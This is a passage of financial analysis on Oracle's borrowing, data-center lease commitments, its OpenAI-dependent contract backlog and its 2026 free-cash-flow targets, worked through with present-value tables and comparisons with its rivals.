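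The bondholders have a reasonable complaint, since banks need time to arrange $38 billion of loans and talks had quite possibly begun by September. But that alone doesn't prove Oracle had a definite plan it was obliged to disclose. Oracle had also just reported $455 billion of contracts, and any careful lender could have worked out that it would need a lot more money to fulfill them. It is also unclear whether Oracle was the borrower. Insurance Journal describes the loans as Oracle's borrowing, while Treasury & Risk describes a debt offering for data centers "tied to Oracle." If the developers were the borrowers, Oracle would owe rent on the buildings instead of owing the banks directly.

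The plaintiffs' law firm, Scott+Scott, says in *Securities Class Action Against Oracle, Major US Banks* (2026) that the case is in the Supreme Court of the State of New York, a trial court despite its name. News outlets had reported no answer from Oracle and no ruling by early December 2026, so the claims remain allegations.

People who bought bonds in February may feel they have a similar grievance. Oracle told them it didn't expect to sell any more that year, then sold more at much higher rates, which almost certainly reduced the value of their bonds. But their legal position looks weaker because Oracle had stated only an expectation.

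### What a record order book proves

Semafor's best counterevidence was the $129 billion of orders for Oracle's February bonds. Investors ordered 5.2 times the amount on sale, compared with 4.2 times for Meta's $30 billion sale the previous October. By this measure, they were keener to lend to Oracle than to Meta, which had far more cash and a much better credit rating.

Orders peaked at $129 billion partly because investors ask for more than they expect to get. A fund that wants $100 million of a popular bond may order $300 million, knowing that the banks will cut everyone back. Some buyers may also have dropped out when the banks lowered the yield by 0.3 percentage points. The main reason for the demand was that Oracle was paying well over the usual rate for a company with its credit rating.

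The September 2025 bonds are the best reason to be careful about interpreting the large February orders. Demand for the September bonds peaked at nearly $88 billion, or 4.9 times the amount on sale, almost the same ratio as in February. Within four months, their buyers had lost over $1 billion on paper and some were suing. In February, The DESK's *Investor Demand* (2026) quoted a more cautious forecast that a good initial reaction would be followed by longer-term worries, which was closer to what happened.

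A sensible fund will also hold only so much of one company's debt, so each bond sale leaves Oracle's most likely buyers with less room for the next one. Oracle is the biggest US corporate bond issuer outside finance. One portfolio manager told IFR that "everyone owns it," and for that reason didn't expect its spreads to fall to the level of similar companies'.

The February demand showed that Oracle could raise $25 billion in a day, but it didn't resolve Hoffman's concern. The later sales are better evidence that investors were still willing to fund Oracle in 2026. It raised another $40 billion after February, including $20 billion in a week when other large companies were competing for the same money.

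But Hoffman called the money "expensive," and this year's borrowing costs have supported the column. Oracle can still profit while borrowing at 7.8% if its contracts earn more than that after rent and running costs. Meta and Microsoft can build for customers who would be barely profitable at Oracle's borrowing rates.

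## Whether lease commitments should count as debt

At the end of August 2026, Oracle had promised to pay $288 billion in rent on data centers it hadn't started renting. That was more than twice what it had borrowed, and none of it was on its balance sheet. Hoffman wrote that such leases "aren't debt in the strict accounting sense" but are debt in practice. This is mostly right, though the amount comparable to Oracle's bonds is below $200 billion.

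### One campus in Michigan

A campus in Saline Township, Michigan, where Oracle plans to run computers for OpenAI, shows how Oracle gets buildings without buying them.

The campus belongs to a company that exists only to build and own it. The developer Related Digital and the investment firm Blackstone jointly own that company, according to Paul Hastings (2026), the law firm that advised the banks on the deal. In April 2026 the company sold $14 billion of bonds, which pay 7.5% interest and fall due in 2045. The bond manager Pimco bought about $10 billion of them, and Blackstone put in about $2 billion of equity, according to Barbuscia, Mutua and Wong in *Oracle data centre US$16 bil financing gets over the line*.

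An Oracle subsidiary rents the whole campus under four leases, which the parent company guarantees, according to the rating agency KBRA (2026). The leases are "triple-net," which means the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The rent has to cover $1.05 billion of interest a year before the campus's owners can repay any of the bonds or earn anything.

If OpenAI leaves, Oracle still owes the rent and has to find another customer. Bisnow's *Related, Oracle Finalizing $16B Data Center Financing Deal* reports that the lenders demanded changes to the leases so that Oracle would have to pay even for capacity it didn't use.

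Oracle is the project company's only tenant. If Oracle stopped paying, Blackstone and Related Digital would lose their money first. The bondholders have a claim on the campus, and Oracle's guarantee would give the project company a claim on Oracle. But a half-empty data center might not be worth $14 billion in a market that has just lost a big tenant.

Construction delays would hurt the owners and bondholders more directly than Oracle, which pays no rent until the landlord hands over a building. Oracle would still lose revenue from its customer in the meantime. According to AI Directory, some investors worried about delays or Oracle leaving the lease, and asked for a yield more than 1 percentage point above that of Oracle's own 2040 bonds.

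They seem to have got something close to it. Oracle's own 20-year bonds paid 6.55% in February, 0.95 points less than the Michigan bonds. On $14 billion, that difference is about $133 million a year, which Oracle presumably pays through the rent. Some of the gap may reflect a change in market interest rates between February and April, but renting is not a cheap way to borrow.

The deal was also hard to close. Blackstone put in half what it had first considered, and Blue Owl Capital, a large investor in data centers, dropped out over the winter. Local opposition to the campus was part of the problem, and so was having Oracle as the tenant. In a January note cited by Bisnow, TD Cowen analysts said that spreads on projects with Oracle as the tenant had reached as much as 4.5 points above standard rates.

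The Michigan deal is one of several like it. Barbuscia and colleagues include the $38 billion for Texas and Wisconsin and $18 billion for a site in New Mexico. With the Michigan bonds, the total is $70 billion, more than half of what Oracle itself owed at the end of May.

### When a lease reaches the balance sheet

Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease when the landlord makes the building available. The tenant records the present value of the promised rent as a liability and the right to use the building as an asset.

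The accounting then depends on the type of lease. A lease is a finance lease if, for example, the tenant will own the building at the end or pays rent worth nearly all of the building's value. The tenant then reports depreciation and interest. Any other lease longer than a year is an operating lease, and the tenant reports an ordinary rent expense. The tenant records a liability on its balance sheet for both kinds.

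A lease that hasn't begun appears only in a note to the accounts. At the end of May 2026, Oracle had committed to pay $313 billion in rent, $53 billion on leases that had begun and $260 billion on leases that hadn't. Its balance sheet showed a lease liability of $37.9 billion.

Oracle surprised investors in December 2025 by disclosing $248 billion of lease commitments as of 30 November, with terms of 15 to 19 years (Oracle, 2025). *Oracle Lease Commits*, by the credit research firm CreditSights, put the previous quarter's total at $100 billion. Two CreditSights analysts called the new total a "bombshell." It appeared in the full quarterly filing, a day after the earnings release and analyst call (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

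Although Oracle had added nearly $150 billion of commitments in three months, CreditSights described its net leverage as stable, at 2.8 times. Net leverage, one of the most common measures of indebtedness, is debt minus cash, divided by a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

The total has kept growing, though more slowly. It was $288 billion on 31 August 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap*. The increase of $40 billion since November understates how much Oracle has signed, because some of the older leases have since begun and moved onto the balance sheet.

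### What $288 billion is worth today

You can't add Oracle's $288 billion of rent to its $125 billion of borrowings. The borrowings figure excludes future interest, while the rent figure is everything Oracle will pay over the next two decades, including the part that covers the landlord's interest.

To compare them, suppose Oracle pays the $288 billion evenly over 15 years, starting a year from now. That is $19.2 billion a year. At an interest rate of 6%, the payments are worth:

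19.2 × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.06 = 19.2 × 9.71 ≈ $186 billion

The first payment is worth $18.1 billion today, but the last is worth only $8.0 billion, because if Oracle invested $8.0 billion now at 6%, it would have $19.2 billion in 15 years.

The present value of Oracle's lease commitments depends on the discount rate. Oracle used an average of 5.7% for the leases on its balance sheet in May, which would give $190 billion. At the 7.8% it paid on its November bonds, the figure would be $166 billion. Oracle's borrowing rate has risen because lenders think it is riskier, but using a higher rate makes the commitments look smaller.

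Spreading the same total over 19 years and discounting it at 6% lowers the estimate to $169 billion. Many of the leases also won't start for another year or two, and each year of delay lowers the value by about 6%. A fair range is perhaps $150 billion to $190 billion, which is still more than everything Oracle has borrowed.

### Is rent a debt?

If Oracle had built the Michigan campus itself, it might have borrowed $14 billion, which would have counted as debt. Because Oracle rents the campus, someone else owes the bonds that paid for it, but Oracle's rent will service them.

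Lenders to these projects look mainly at Oracle's credit. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) explains that the tenant's credit and the guarantee behind the lease limit how highly a data center bond can be rated. KBRA rated the Michigan bonds BBB, the same as Fitch's rating of Oracle. In one case Oracle also guaranteed up to $3.3 billion of a landlord's borrowing, which was due in September 2026, and it's hard to see that guarantee as anything but debt.

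The rent will also be large compared with Oracle's interest expense, which was $4.6 billion in fiscal 2026. Oracle paid $3.0 billion on its leases that year, but once all the leases have begun, the rent will average $15 billion to $19 billion a year, depending on whether they run for 19 years or 15. If Oracle ever struggles to pay its bills, the rent will probably be a bigger problem than the interest.

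There are also good arguments against counting the leases as debt. Oracle has already received and mostly spent the money from its bonds, while its lease commitments are promises to pay for data centers that the landlords haven't delivered yet. Companies don't count their next 15 years of wages as debt either, although they can lay off employees, and Oracle can't easily get out of a lease.

Rent also has no maturity date. Oracle has to repay or refinance $10.1 billion of borrowings in fiscal 2028, whatever the bond market is like that year. Rent comes due in installments, and it is the landlord who has to refinance the building.

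Bankruptcy law also treats leases and debt differently. A bankrupt American company can generally reject a lease, and the law caps the landlord's claim for future rent at between one and three years' worth, whereas a bondholder can claim the full principal. Three years of Oracle's new rent would be at most about $58 billion, so $288 billion greatly overstates the lease claims that would compete with its bondholders for the same assets. The cap does little to help shareholders, who would normally have lost everything by then.

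Oracle's main defense is that customers will cover the rent. But Cape Fear Advisors' *Oracle, Adding It Up* quotes a warning in Oracle's accounts that its data center leases "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer ..." If a customer left, Oracle could sublet the building, and recovering only part of the rent would reduce the damage a lot. But OpenAI is most likely to leave when demand for AI computing is weak, and Oracle would then be looking for a new tenant at the same time as many other landlords.

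Whether to count the $288 billion in lease commitments as debt depends on what the reader wants to know. Most of it has little effect on whether Oracle can pay its bills this winter, but an estimate of what would happen to Oracle if its biggest customer failed in 2029 should include nearly all of it, at its present value.

### What the rating agencies add

S&P and Moody's both count the lease liabilities on a company's balance sheet as debt. When they compare debt with earnings, they also add the rent back to earnings to avoid counting the lease twice.

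The table below shows roughly how that changes Oracle's figures at the end of May 2026. Earnings are before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, and in the lower two rows they are also before operating lease costs of $2.8 billion.

| | Debt, $ billion | Yearly earnings, $ billion | Debt ÷ earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowings only | 129.5 | 29.9 | 4.3 |
| With leases that had begun | 167.4 | 32.7 | 5.1 |
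| With leases not yet begun (at 6% over 15 years) | 335.7 | 32.7 | 10.3 |

The agencies make other adjustments too, so their published ratios will differ. The middle row is closest to their method.

The bottom row is unfair to Oracle because it includes rent on buildings that aren't earning anything yet. To get back to 5.1, Oracle's earnings before rent would have to double to about $66 billion a year. That is conceivable for a company whose cloud infrastructure revenue more than doubled in the year to August, but the earnings would have to arrive at about the same time as the leases begin.

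An agency can deal with this by adding each lease to debt in the year it expects the lease to begin, and including the expected earnings in its forecast for the same year. The rating then depends on whether the agency believes the customers will provide those earnings, so two analysts who agree on how to treat leases can still rate Oracle differently.

S&P's concern extends beyond Oracle. In research on six companies it classed as hyperscalers, including Oracle and SpaceX, it said it was watching debt-like contractual commitments, among other things, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). It expected the companies' free cash flow to be negative in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only around 2029.

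### The rivals' leases

Oracle's commitments at the end of November 2025 were 11.1 times its operating cash flow for the previous year. By August 2026 they were 6.1 times, because operating cash flow had more than doubled. Excluding as much as $16 billion of customer prepayments from operating cash flow would raise the August ratio to about 9.3.

The rivals rent data centers too, but they would need enormous commitments to be in the same position:

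| $ billion | Latest annual operating cash flow | Commitments equal to 6.1 years of it |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 47.0 | 288 (actual) |
| Meta | 115.8 | 710 |
| Microsoft | 160.5 | 980 |
| Amazon | 168.3 | 1,030 |
| Alphabet | 179.6 | 1,100 |

Microsoft is the most useful comparison because it has rented on a large scale for years. In its annual report for the year to June 2024, it disclosed about $117 billion of leases that hadn't begun, mostly finance leases for data centers, which was about one year's operating cash flow. The total has probably grown since, but even if it had tripled, it would now be a little over two years' operating cash flow.

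Microsoft's capital spending also looks larger when it includes finance leases. From July to September 2026, it was $45.2 billion with them and $39.4 billion without them. A finance lease gives Microsoft the use of a building without an upfront payment, so the $5.8 billion difference didn't reduce its free cash flow of $18.6 billion. If Microsoft had paid cash for those assets, its free cash flow would still have been $12.8 billion.

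王 reports that Microsoft had planned to spend about $50 billion in the quarter but fell short, partly because outside providers delivered leased computing facilities late.

The same adjustment makes Oracle look much worse. In fiscal 2026 it began finance leases worth $4.9 billion and operating leases worth $18.2 billion. If it had bought those assets, its capex would have been $78.8 billion instead of $55.7 billion, or 246% of operating cash flow instead of 174%. Microsoft's wider measure of spending would add only the $4.9 billion in finance leases, since it excludes operating leases.

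Meta has made long commitments look short through a joint venture with Blue Owl, formed in October 2025 to build Hyperion, a data center campus in Louisiana that would cost about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Pimco was the main buyer of the bonds for Hyperion, as it was in Michigan, but the interest rate was only about 6.6%.

Meta rents the campus from the venture on four-year leases that it can extend. A lender wouldn't normally lend this much against four years of rent, so Meta also gave a guarantee covering the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth too little, Meta has to make up some of the difference, up to a cap.

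Accounting rules count the rent for an extension only if the tenant is reasonably certain to extend. A four-year lease can therefore produce a much smaller commitment than a 15-year lease on the same building, even if the tenant has promised the lenders nearly as much protection. If Oracle had rented the Michigan campus for four years, the commitment in its accounts would have been about a quarter of that for a 15-year lease at the same yearly rent.

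This makes Meta's reported commitments a poor guide to its real exposure. But including the full $27 billion cost of Hyperion would raise them by an amount equal to only 23% of Meta's operating cash flow for 2025.

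## Whether Oracle's contracts will turn into cash

At the end of August 2026, Oracle had signed contracts for $664 billion of revenue it had not yet recognized, more than seven times the revenue it expects this fiscal year. These contracts make its revenue targets believable if customers pay. Its free cash flow target is much harder to believe, because capital spending would have to fall sharply while sales kept growing. Almost half of the contracts also depend on OpenAI.

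### What the backlog measures

According to Oracle's annual report, its remaining performance obligations, or RPO, include amounts it will bill later, bills that customers haven't paid yet, and money customers have already paid for services it still owes them. Part of the total is therefore cash that Oracle has already received. Oracle received $16 billion of large prepayments between June 2025 and August 2026. As it delivers the prepaid computing, it will record revenue without receiving any more cash.

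RPO isn't profit either, since Oracle has to pay for chips, power and rent to earn it. But RPO leaves out some usage-based payments, so a customer that uses more than it promised to would bring in extra revenue.

Oracle's RPO was $523 billion at the end of November 2025, $553 billion in February 2026, $638 billion in May and $664 billion in August. These increases understate how much the company sold, because RPO falls when Oracle recognizes revenue. From June to August, RPO rose by $26 billion while Oracle recognized $19.3 billion in revenue, so new contracts and renewals may have totaled about $45 billion. More than $30 billion of that was for AI.

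Oracle expected to recognize 12% of the May total within a year, 34% over the following two years, 34% over the two years after that, and the remaining 20% later.

### How much of it is OpenAI

When the rating agency S&P downgraded Oracle in July, it named OpenAI as a key credit risk and estimated that OpenAI accounted for about half of Oracle's $638 billion backlog, according to 董's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级，点名OpenAI为“信用风险”*. In November, Dubitsky estimated OpenAI's share at about 45% of a $664 billion backlog. Both estimates come to about $300 billion, the reported value of OpenAI's 2025 contract, so each may simply be that value divided by the backlog at the time. If so, the percentage fell because Oracle signed other customers, and OpenAI still owes it about as much as before.

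Very little of this has reached Oracle's revenue yet. No customer accounted for as much as 10% of its revenue in fiscal 2026, so OpenAI contributed less than $6.7 billion.

Oracle gives a timetable only for its whole backlog, but that is enough to estimate roughly the least OpenAI would have to pay by May 2031. If OpenAI accounts for half of the $638 billion backlog, its share is $319 billion. About $128 billion of the backlog falls due after May 2031. Even if OpenAI owed all of that, it would still owe $191 billion before then, or an average of $38 billion a year, which is more than five times the most it could have contributed in fiscal 2026.

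In February OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion, nearly 70 times its annualized revenue (Roytburg, 2026, *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’*). Its revenue has grown since, so the gap is now smaller. In March Oracle said that some of the largest buyers of AI computing had "recently strengthened their financial positions quite substantially," though it didn't name them. But OpenAI also has to pay its staff and other suppliers out of its revenue.

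OpenAI has responded by continuing to raise money, in larger rounds at higher valuations. Two reports from the summer suggest that this could get harder. OpenAI had reportedly put off its stock market listing until 2027, and lenders had reportedly cut a loan to the Japanese investor SoftBank from $10 billion to $6 billion because they struggled to value the OpenAI shares securing it. Neither report means that OpenAI is short of cash, but the company may still be relying on private investors when Oracle's revenue targets begin their steepest rise in June 2027.

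Dubitsky writes that "OpenAI is essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating." Lenders who would hesitate to lend OpenAI hundreds of billions of dollars lend to Oracle and its landlords instead, and OpenAI pays Oracle over several years. Oracle can reasonably charge for this service, but its bondholders carry a risk they might have refused if OpenAI had asked to borrow from them directly.

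### "Highly confident"

On 2 February, with investors nervous about OpenAI, Oracle posted on X that it was "highly confident" OpenAI could raise funds and meet its commitments. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just said that Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI was "never a commitment." Oracle said the Nvidia deal had "zero impact on our financial relationship with OpenAI."

Oracle's shares had risen that morning but closed down 2.79%. The venture capitalist Alex Kolicich called Oracle's post "literally bank-run language." The post made people wonder who had raised concerns, much as a bank does when it announces that its deposits are safe.

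The price of insuring Oracle's debt fell 17% on the same day, so lenders became less worried while shareholders became more worried. These reactions are compatible, because Oracle had just promised to raise about $25 billion by selling equity, which gives lenders more protection at the shareholders' expense. Shareholders also depend more on OpenAI's contract being profitable, whereas lenders only need Oracle to survive. But the post contained no new information about OpenAI's finances, and a fall of less than 3% in the share price is weak evidence of anything more than nervousness.

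### Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet

Microsoft had gone through something similar a week earlier, when its market value fell by $360 billion after it disclosed that OpenAI accounted for 45% of its $625 billion backlog. Investors were also unhappy about its AI spending.

Microsoft therefore depended on OpenAI for about the same percentage of its backlog as Oracle does. But Microsoft's OpenAI contracts, worth about $281 billion, equaled less than two years of its operating cash flow, while Oracle's equal more than six years of its own, even on Dubitsky's lower estimate. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose a lot of revenue, but Oracle might face a crisis.

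Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, buys computing from Amazon and Alphabet, and both own stakes in the company. If Anthropic got into financial trouble, they would lose a customer and money on their investment. But a contract with a single AI company would have to exceed $1 trillion to be as large relative to Amazon's or Alphabet's operating cash flow as OpenAI's contract is relative to Oracle's.

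S&P also noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run enormous services of their own, which could use some of the computers an AI customer left behind. Oracle has much less use for such computers and would have to find another customer. S&P still thought OpenAI's collapse would seriously damage the three larger companies.

### Chips that customers pay for

In June, Oracle reported $75 billion of hardware as either prepaid or supplied by customers, slightly more than the $70 billion of its own money it plans to spend on capex in fiscal 2027.

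Oracle's accounting treats large prepayments much like loans and charges interest on them at roughly the rate Oracle would pay to borrow. Suppose a customer pays $100 million today for computing that Oracle will deliver evenly over five years. At 7.8%, the average rate on the November bonds, the yearly delivery is worth:

100 × 0.078 ÷ (1 − 1.078⁻⁵) ≈ $24.9 million

Over five years, Oracle records about $125 million of revenue and $25 million of interest expense. It doesn't have to return any cash as long as it delivers the computing. But if a data center opens late, Oracle owes computing it can't yet supply, and it has already spent the money on chips.

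Oracle told analysts in June that letting customers bring their own hardware doesn't dilute its margins, according to Zacks. That may be true even if Oracle earns much less. Take the $6 million rack from earlier and suppose the customer pays $2 million a year, of which $0.5 million goes on power and staff and $1 million on depreciation. Oracle makes $0.5 million, a margin of 25%. If the customer supplies the rack, Oracle might charge only $0.7 million and keep $0.2 million. Its margin rises to 29%, but its profit falls by 60%. (These prices are invented.)

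Oracle could still be right to accept the smaller profit, because it no longer has to find $6 million. It pays nearly 8% on new debt, so it has reason to prefer business that needs little capital. Meta or Microsoft could afford to buy the rack and keep the full profit.

If a customer that has prepaid fails, Oracle still owns the chips and can rent them to somebody else. But if the customer supplied the chips, its creditors may take them, leaving Oracle with an empty building. Neither arrangement pays for the building, which Oracle has usually leased for 15 to 19 years, several times as long as the chips are likely to last.

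Oracle may also have to wait for some of the money. Outlook Business reports that Hilary Maxson, Oracle's chief financial officer since April, expected customers to repay $20 billion to $25 billion of fiscal 2027 capital spending but gave no timeline. Oracle had received $11.4 billion of prepayments by the end of August, probably about half of the expected total. Until the rest arrives, it may have to buy chips before its customers pay for them.

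Maxson also expected gross margins to fall during fiscal 2027 as new data centers opened, then improve quickly once customers were paying in full. Chief executive Clay Magouyrk said Oracle agreed to fixed prices only after locking in enough of its own costs, and otherwise passed cost changes on to customers. This should limit the damage from expensive chips or construction. Power may be a bigger problem, since Oracle warns in its annual report that rising energy costs can hurt margins where customers' prices are fixed.

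### The October targets

On 28 October 2026, Oracle told investors when it expected to stop needing their money:

| | Target |
|---|---|
| Free cash flow | Positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 (December 2027 to May 2028), and $30 billion or more in fiscal 2029 |
| New funding | No more than $20 billion through fiscal 2030, half from shares and half from debt |
| Capex | Highest in fiscal 2027 and 2028 |
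| Revenue | At least $225 billion in fiscal 2030 |
| Net debt | Below 3.5 times yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation in fiscal 2029 |

According to Reuters' *Oracle expects to turn cash flow positive in second half* (2026), Maxson said Oracle would begin funding its own growth in fiscal 2029. If it does, Oracle would no longer fit Hoffman's description.

The $20 billion limit covers share sales as well as borrowing, so Oracle could add only $10 billion of debt. Some headlines described it as a limit on borrowing, including that of Ehsan (2026), *Oracle Just Promised $30 Billion in Free Cash Flow*, although the article gives the correct split. Oracle may also replace old bonds as they fall due, because refinancing doesn't count. Maxson called the $20 billion "the final amount needed to fund the remainder of this cycle," and Oracle raised all of it within a week. To stay within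 the limit, it can't sell more shares or add to its debt until May 2030.

Oracle said it would also rely on prepayments, customers' own hardware and vendor financing, in which a supplier delivers equipment now and lets Oracle pay later. Vendor financing is a form of borrowing, but it could make the free cash flow target easier to hit, because US accounting rules generally treat payments made long after delivery as debt repayments rather than capex. Oracle could therefore report $30 billion of free cash flow while still paying suppliers for earlier equipment.

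Oracle already meets the debt target if leases don't count as debt. Its latest reported borrowings were $125 billion and its cash was $36 billion, which leaves net debt of about 3 times its fiscal 2026 earnings on this measure. If leases do count, the target is much harder to meet.

Oracle's stock rose as much as 14% during the day and closed up 10.7% at $144.54. By the last close before the company priced its November share sale, the stock had fallen back to $130.67, almost exactly where it had started.

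*Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow* (Dina, 2026) reported that analysts had expected negative free cash flow in fiscal 2029. But in June, TheStreet (2026) had reported that analysts forecast $17.3 billion for that year. The two reports may have used different groups of analysts, or forecasts may have worsened over the summer. Either way, Oracle's $30 billion target is well above what analysts expected.

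### Are there enough contracts?

Oracle expects to recognize half of its $664 billion backlog as revenue over 36 months, which would average about $110 billion a year. That is more than the whole company's current annual revenue, and Oracle forecasts total revenue of at least $90 billion for fiscal 2027.

The average doesn't show the steep rise, though. The May timetable is below, beside the revenue targets from *Financial Outlook* (Kehring, 2025), with the fiscal 2027 target updated to $90 billion.

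| | Revenue target, $ billion | Already under contract in May 2026, $ billion | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 | 90 | 77 | 85% |
| Fiscal 2028 and 2029 together | 130 + 185 | 217 | 69% |
| Fiscal 2030 | 225 | about 108 | 48% |

For fiscal 2028 and 2029, the targets exceed the contracts by about $98 billion, or $49 billion a year. Oracle's businesses other than cloud infrastructure brought in $49 billion in fiscal 2026, mostly from software support and subscriptions that customers tend to renew. Some of that revenue is already in the backlog, so Oracle will still need new customers, but the targets for those two years don't require an extraordinary sales effort.

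The fiscal 2030 target depends more on contracts Oracle hadn't signed by May. Even if the older businesses bring in $49 billion on top of the backlog, Oracle will be nearly $70 billion short. It has more than three years to fill that gap. It signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts between June and August, although customers will pay for those over several years.

Oracle also has to finish the data centers on time, since customers pay for computing only once they can use it. Maxson said in October that Oracle would add seven gigawatts of capacity over the next couple of years and pass ten gigawatts in total by the end of fiscal 2028. To do that, it needs to add about one gigawatt a quarter. From June to August it delivered 0.85 gigawatts, along with more than 300,000 AI chips. That is close to the pace it needs, but Oracle has managed it for only one quarter.

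### What fiscal 2029 would have to look like

At the target revenue of $185 billion, the capex that would leave Oracle $30 billion of free cash flow depends on how much of each dollar of revenue becomes operating cash:

| Operating cash flow as a share of revenue | Operating cash flow, $ billion | Capex that leaves $30 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 36% (as in fiscal 2025) | 67 | 37 |
| 41% (fiscal 2026 without large prepayments) | 75 | 45 |
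| 47% (fiscal 2026 as reported) | 88 | 58 |
| 54% | 100 | 70 |

The 41% row is a reasonable middle case. Rent and interest will take a larger share of Oracle's revenue as its leases begin, and renting out computers leaves less cash per dollar than selling software. But Oracle should be able to spread its other costs over much higher revenue.

In that case, Oracle could spend about $45 billion on capex in fiscal 2029, over a third less than the $70 billion of its own money it plans to spend this year. To keep spending $70 billion, it would have to turn 54 cents of every dollar of revenue into operating cash. The figure was about 65 cents in the year to August 2026, but only about 43 cents excluding large customer prepayments. Those prepayments pay for chips on top of the $70 billion.

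Oracle wants revenue to rise by another $40 billion in fiscal 2030, which makes cutting capex that much less plausible. If its own capex stays at $70 billion in fiscal 2028, it will have spent about $190 billion over three years to raise yearly revenue by $118 billion between fiscal 2026 and 2029, or roughly $1.60 for each extra dollar. At that rate, adding another $40 billion in yearly revenue would require about $65 billion of capex. Oracle would have paid for some of that capacity earlier, and customers may supply more of the chips. Without either, it would be hard to meet both the free cash flow and revenue targets.

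### Will the money last?

Oracle also needs enough cash to last the next year or so. The estimate below runs to the end of November 2027, after which Oracle expects positive free cash flow. It assumes that 41% of revenue becomes operating cash, that Oracle's own capex stays at $70 billion a year, and that revenue is $60 billion in the first half of fiscal 2028, a little under half of that year's target.

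| | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Latest reported cash (August 2026) | 36.4 |
| November bond and share sales | +20.0 |
| Free cash flow, September 2026 to May 2027 | −28.0 |
| Free cash flow, June to November 2027 | −10.6 |
| Dividends over the 15 months | −8.2 |
| Left at the end of November 2027 | 9.6 |

The plan works, but it leaves only about $10 billion to spare, which is less than two months of capex at the planned rate. Oracle also had a $10 billion bank credit line, unused at the end of May. Drawing on it would presumably count as new debt, so it would help in an emergency but break the October limit.

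The analysts' June forecast was much worse. They expected Oracle to use up more than $85 billion over two years, presumably fiscal 2027 and 2028, which would leave it about $35 billion short by May 2028 if it kept paying dividends. Analysts have probably become more optimistic since the October targets, but if their June forecast was right, suppliers and customers would have to cover most of the shortfall.

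### Delays and customers who don't pay

A delay would hurt the fiscal 2029 target but wouldn't necessarily ruin Oracle. If revenue ran six months late while capex stayed at $45 billion, free cash flow would be about $19 billion instead of $30 billion. If revenue ran a year late, free cash flow would be about $8 billion, barely enough to cover the dividend. When a building is late, Oracle saves some rent because the lease hasn't started, and it may also be able to put off buying the chips.

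Losing OpenAI would be far worse. Oracle's May backlog should bring in about $108 billion a year in fiscal 2028 and 2029, probably including around $50 billion a year from OpenAI. If OpenAI paid nothing in fiscal 2029 and Oracle could avoid a quarter of the related costs, mostly by using less power, operating cash flow would fall by about $38 billion. That would turn the $30 billion surplus into a shortfall of about $8 billion.

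If OpenAI paid only half of what it owed in fiscal 2029, Oracle would still have a surplus of about $11 billion. It could also rent the unused computers to other customers and cancel some planned construction, so a partial default that year looks survivable. The same default in 2027 would come when Oracle was still spending more than it brought in, had little spare cash and had used up its funding limit.

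Oracle acknowledges this risk in general terms in its annual report, warning that "some of our customers may be highly leveraged" and that its credit checks can't eliminate the risk of nonpayment. It also says it can adjust the timing of some capex, although the chips and data centers it has already promised to customers are the hardest to postpone.

### Oracle's record against its own forecasts

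| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 revenue | More than $66 billion (2024), then $67 billion | $67.4 billion |
| Fiscal 2026 adjusted earnings per share | $6.85 (October 2025) | $7.63, or $6.83 without one-time investment gains |
| Fiscal 2026 capex | $35 billion, then $50 billion | $55.7 billion |
| New capacity, June to August 2026 | Close to 1 gigawatt | 0.85 gigawatts |
| Further bonds in 2026 after February | None | $10 billion |

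Oracle has been good at forecasting revenue. In 2024 it was aiming for at least $104 billion of revenue in fiscal 2029, and a year later it raised that target to $185 billion. The contracts it signed in between justify much of the increase, but Oracle has yet to show that it can grow that fast.

Oracle has been much worse at forecasting its spending. Capex for fiscal 2026 was 59% above the $35 billion forecast, partly because Oracle signed more contracts during the year and had to build for them. The miss against its later $50 billion forecast is harder to excuse, because Oracle repeated that forecast on 10 March, less than twelve weeks before the fiscal year ended, and still overshot it by 11%. Chips that customers had prepaid for may account for most of that difference, since Oracle received $4.6 billion of large prepayments that year and counts chips bought with them as capex.

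Oracle's free cash flow target depends on its forecasts of both revenue and capital spending, so its good record on revenue is only partly reassuring. If it planned $45 billion of capital spending for fiscal 2029 and overspent by 11%, free cash flow would fall about $5 billion short of the $30 billion target. Overspending by 59% would use up nearly all of the $30 billion.
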